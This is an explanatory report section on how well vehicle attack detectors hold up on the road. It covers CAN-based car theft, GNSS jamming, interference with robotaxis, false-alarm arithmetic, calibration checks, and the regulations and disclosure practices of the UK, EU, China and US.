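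Records from normal use can't replace the tests, because a defence that stops 70% of attacks and fails to detect the rest will have a nearly perfect record in its own logs. Shaffer and Voicu therefore combine the logs with staged attacks and expert opinion. How the attacks are staged also matters. The GNSS test that confused spoofing with jamming did so far more often on real recordings than in simulation, so a defence graph filled in from simulations could be as misleading as one filled in from scores.

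## How well do these methods hold up outside the laboratory?

Criminals falsify vehicles' data on public roads, but the recorded cases differ greatly from the attacks studied in research. Most are thefts, and nearly all involve human-driven vehicles.

### What has happened on public roads

Car theft using false CAN messages is the real-world attack that most clearly matches the research. Thieves use devices that send fabricated messages over a car's internal network to unlock the car, disarm the alarm and enable the ignition without a key, according to Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026).

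Nobody seems to publish a count of these thefts. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) quotes a Metropolitan Police estimate that thieves use electronic devices in about 60% of vehicle thefts in London. That figure includes thefts using devices that jam or relay a key fob's signal, which may be far more common. According to NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, the National Police Chiefs' Council believes electronic devices play a part in most recent UK vehicle thefts, but it doesn't separate the types of device either.

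Britain created a new offence for keyless car theft devices in 2026, but sources disagree on whether it has taken effect. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* treats the devices as already illegal. The law firm DWF, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026 what changes await further enactment*, lists the measure among those awaiting commencement. In July 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the section on proof for the offence as not in force.

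A detector aimed at these thefts would work under different conditions from those in most studies, because the car is parked and much of the normal traffic in public CAN datasets comes from moving cars.

GNSS interference is common in some places, but there are few reports of its effect on driving. Thieves in the United States have stolen more than $100 million of data centre equipment in transit since June 2026, and in one of the largest thefts they falsified the shipment's tracking coordinates, according to *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) from RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. The false position misled the people tracking the cargo, but nothing suggests it affected how the truck drove.

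GPS jamming around the Baltic is regional in scale. The map in Katola (2026), *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, marks areas where more than 10% of aircraft had trouble with GPS on 22 November. One flight approaching Kuopio in Finland had to climb again before landing. Aircraft are in view of far more transmitters than a car between buildings, so these data are a poor guide to reception on the road.

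Poland has better evidence from the ground. China Daily's *Positioning service fails in Poland as GPS jams* (2026) describes a surge of disruption that summer at a monitoring station run by the National Institute of Telecommunications. Interference lasted 90 hours in Pomerania in July, according to Interia Biznes' *Zła pozycja hulajnogi czy dostawcy jedzenia?* (2026), whose title refers to wrong positions for scooters and food couriers. Such errors inconvenience riders, who can still see where they are.

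People who interfere with robotaxis have mostly used cruder methods. A man in Denver has thrown eggs at Waymo cars around 30 times since the service began there in September 2026 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). He also stops the cars with traffic cones, which the software treats as a road closure (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Waymo puts the cost at about $2,000, and the district attorney has not brought charges.

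None of the detectors in the earlier sections would help against this attack, because the cones are real and the car perceives them correctly. The attacker exploits the car's cautious driving behavior rather than its sensors.

### Demonstrations and missing reports

Researchers' demonstrations are different from criminal attacks. The 2015 Jeep takeover happened on a public highway, but the driver had agreed to it. In July 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego showed that they could unlock cars fitted with an add-on alarm, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *UCSD researchers discover flaw in KARR anti-theft system*. Their work proves that a product many drivers own has a weakness, but it doesn't show that thieves have used it.

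As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone crashing an autonomous vehicle in normal service by falsifying its sensor readings. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it is weaker than it seems because the reporting systems are designed to record other things.

The main American data come from a federal order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Khan and colleagues cite 617 such crashes between July 2021 and May 2024. Companies need not report interference that ends without a crash. If an attack did cause a crash, the report might describe only a vehicle that braked for no visible reason, as it would for a software fault. Police record that a car was stolen, but seldom how the thief started it.

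### What 1% means at ten decisions a second

Because attacks are rare, a detector's false positive rate matters more than its detection rate. A detector that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a 1% false positive rate gives 360 false alarms an hour.

The numbers are worse for a fleet. Stumpf reports that Waymo's cars cover 4 million driverless miles a week, which is 200,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour.

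| False positive rate per decision | False alarms per vehicle per hour | False alarms across the fleet per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 360 | 72 million |
| 0.1% | 36 | 7.2 million |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 720,000 |
| One in a billion | 0.000036 | 7 |

If one car in the fleet were attacked each week, about seven in eight alarms would be false, even with the detector in the last row.

Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, requiring three consecutive alarms at a 1% false-alarm rate would leave one false alarm every 28 hours and delay detection by a few tenths of a second. In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, so the gain is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

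Attack rates vary by location, and a model with an explicit prior can account for this. The 90 hours of interference in Pomerania amount to 12% of July, so a car there should treat jamming as a routine explanation for a lost GNSS position, while a car in Denver probably shouldn't.

### What can a vehicle do with a doubtful alarm?

Braking hard to avoid an accident can cause one. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes hard for an object that isn't there, and a driver following 15 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react. The second car covers 21 metres in that time, so it hits the first even if both brake equally hard. False braking also happens without an attacker. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months.

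So the response should depend on how probable the attack is and how much harm the response would do if the alarm were false. The earlier rule for setting an alarm threshold also works for each response separately. Suppose failing to respond to an attack is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down slightly when there is no attack, but only ten times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop. The car should then slow down once the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.1%, and make an emergency stop only above about 9%. At 5%, it would slow down and keep checking for signs of an attack.

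Between those two extremes, the car can give the suspect sensor less weight, leave more room ahead, avoid lane changes, or ask a remote operator to look at the scene, provided the radio link isn't also suspect. If doubt persists, it can make a controlled stop. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, aims for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared in such a stop. From 60 km/h, that takes about four seconds and 35 metres, assuming the car can still tell where its lane is.

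Even a gentle stop isn't always safe. The man in Denver wants the car to stop, and *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandals attacking a Waymo with a helpless passenger inside.

Jamming also affects every vehicle in an area at once, so a policy of stopping when GNSS fails could halt a whole fleet on the same few streets. Barmann reports that San Francisco's mayor had already complained to the state about Waymos adding to July 4th traffic, with no jamming involved. For robotaxis, continuing at reduced speed using LiDAR and a map is probably the better default when only GNSS has failed.

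### How realistic are the tests?

Many of the published results come from simulation, edited recordings or software that inserts false values directly. These techniques are cheap and safe, and they show well how a detector responds to a false reading, but they can't show how often a real attack would produce that reading or what else it would disturb. Real signals can also be harder to classify, as they were for the GNSS test that confused spoofing with jamming.

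Road trials are also limited, because researchers cannot responsibly hide a real pedestrian from a self-driving car. They instead use closed tracks, inflatable targets and low speeds.

Khan and colleagues also find a bias towards short evaluations. A detector that works for a few minutes may behave differently after a season of accumulating dirt and calibration drift. Zhang and colleagues compared their work with seven earlier surveys of attacks and found that most did not address whether an attack works outside the original study's setting.

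Small datasets of normal driving can't show that a detector has a low false alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in T hours, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/T an hour (the "rule of three", at 95% confidence). nuScenes, the driving dataset that several LiDAR studies use, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about 5.6 hours. A detector that raised no false alarms on all of it could still raise one about every two hours. Showing that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of varied driving with none.

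Those hours of driving don't need to include attacks, so fleet operators already have them. Most university researchers don't, which may be why papers report rates per scan or per record on the same few public datasets.

A team that builds a detector usually also picks the attacks for testing it. Detectors have often performed poorly when other teams retested them, as PercepGuard and CANet did. Retests can also be biased, because a team comparing an old detector with its own new one has little reason to tune the old one carefully. The CANet retest is less open to that doubt, since Koltai and colleagues were comparing published detectors, none of which were their own.

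Few papers test their detector against an attacker who understands it and adapts to it. PercepGuard and SAVIOR are partial exceptions. PercepGuard was tested against informed attackers, and the SAVIOR paper measured the harm an undetected attack could do.

Research on image recognition suggests that it matters whether tests include attackers who adapt to the defence. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 13 published defences and got past all of them. Vehicles differ in that an attacker on a road has less control than one who can edit an image directly. Still, a detection rate measured against attackers who ignore the detector is best read as an upper limit on the rate against those who try to evade it.

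An AUC does not measure how quickly a detector catches an attack, and for many of the CAN and object detectors, papers give the computing time per scan but not how long an attack lasts before the alarm. Where papers do give an average delay, it can mislead because it leaves out the attacks that the detector never catches. A detector that catches half the attacks in one second and misses the rest can have a shorter average delay than one that catches them all in two seconds.

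A more useful figure would be the share of attacks detected in time for the vehicle to avoid harm. Fahim and colleagues include this time limit in their mathematical definition of detectability, but hardly any experiments report the share.

### Do stated probabilities match what happens?

A model that outputs "80% attack" is calibrated if about 80% of the cases that get this figure really are attacks. Checking takes nothing more than sorting the model's outputs into groups and counting. Here is an invented example with 650 records:

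| Stated probability | Records | Actual attacks | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 10% | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| About 50% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| About 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

Expected calibration error, the usual summary, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of records in each group. Here it is (500 × 2 + 100 × 20 + 50 × 20) / 650, or about 6 percentage points. The gap is 20 points in both groups where the car would act, but the average is much lower because most records are in the group with a 2-point gap.

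Few of the probabilistic models described earlier come with such a check. Their papers report accuracy or AUC, and a model can score well on both while its probabilities are badly wrong. This omission is serious because the main advantage of these models over a plain alarm is that they output a probability.

Calibration on a test set doesn't carry over to the road if attacks are more common in the test, as they were in the recordings from Bezemskij and colleagues' robot. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often attacks happen on the road, but real attacks are too rare to verify the result. They can check the model's probabilities for ordinary events that a fleet sees often, such as dirty lenses, failing sensors and urban reflections. If a model gives a 70% probability of a sensor fault and the workshop confirms a fault in only 30% of those cases, engineers shouldn't trust its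 attack probabilities either.

### Do any rules require a particular detector?

UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars sold in the European Union since July 2024, requires manufacturers to equip vehicles to detect and prevent cyber-attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring, and keep data that lets investigators analyse an attack afterwards. At least once a year, manufacturers must report the results of that monitoring, including any new attacks, to the approval authority and confirm that their protections still work.

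The regulation's list of example threats includes some in the physical domain, such as false GNSS messages and the use of a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor. Under the regulation, manufacturers should consider measures to detect malicious messages on the internal network. It doesn't name a detection method or set a minimum detection rate, maximum false positive rate or time limit.

China's GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, is more concrete and includes test procedures. A vehicle must recognize denial-of-service attacks on its communication channels, including the CAN bus, and handle the malicious packets, for example by discarding them. It must also log important security events and keep the logs for at least six months. The standard leaves the choice of algorithm to the manufacturer. Flooding is the easiest CAN attack to detect, so a car could meet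 the denial-of-service requirement with a simple rate check and still miss a masquerade attack.

The United States had no federal equivalent of either at the start of 2026. NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance, last revised in 2022, advises manufacturers to consider GPS spoofing, altered road signs and interference with LiDAR, radar and cameras, but it is voluntary. Starting with model year 2027, a Commerce Department rule restricts connected-vehicle software linked to China or Russia, but it does not address how a car detects an attack.

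California requires more of driverless cars than the federal government does. A company that wants to deploy them must certify that they meet industry standards for defending against, detecting and responding to cyber-attacks and false control commands. The state relies on this certification, and the standards don't prescribe a detector either.

Regulators have good reasons not to prescribe a detection method. A rule requiring a chi-square test would have been outdated for slow drift from the start, and attackers would know what to expect. Performance requirements would avoid that problem, but regulators would first need an agreed set of attacks to test against, which researchers have not produced.

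### What manufacturers disclose

Little information about how these methods perform on the road reaches the public. Manufacturers send their Regulation 155 reports to the approval authority. Carmakers share threat information through an industry body, Auto-ISAC, mainly among its members. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash data, and describes its sensors and safety process in general terms. No manufacturer appears to publish how often an onboard attack detector raises an alarm, what share of those alarms are false, or what the vehicle does next.

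US recall law requires manufacturers to disclose some information, but only after they decide that a problem is a safety defect. FCA US, for example, disputed that the Jeep vulnerability was a safety defect.

Manufacturers have a fair argument for keeping detection thresholds secret, since an attacker who knew them could stay just below them. The argument is much weaker for the number of false alarms per 1,000 hours of normal driving. An attacker could learn almost nothing about the thresholds from that number, and it is the hardest figure for outside researchers to measure.
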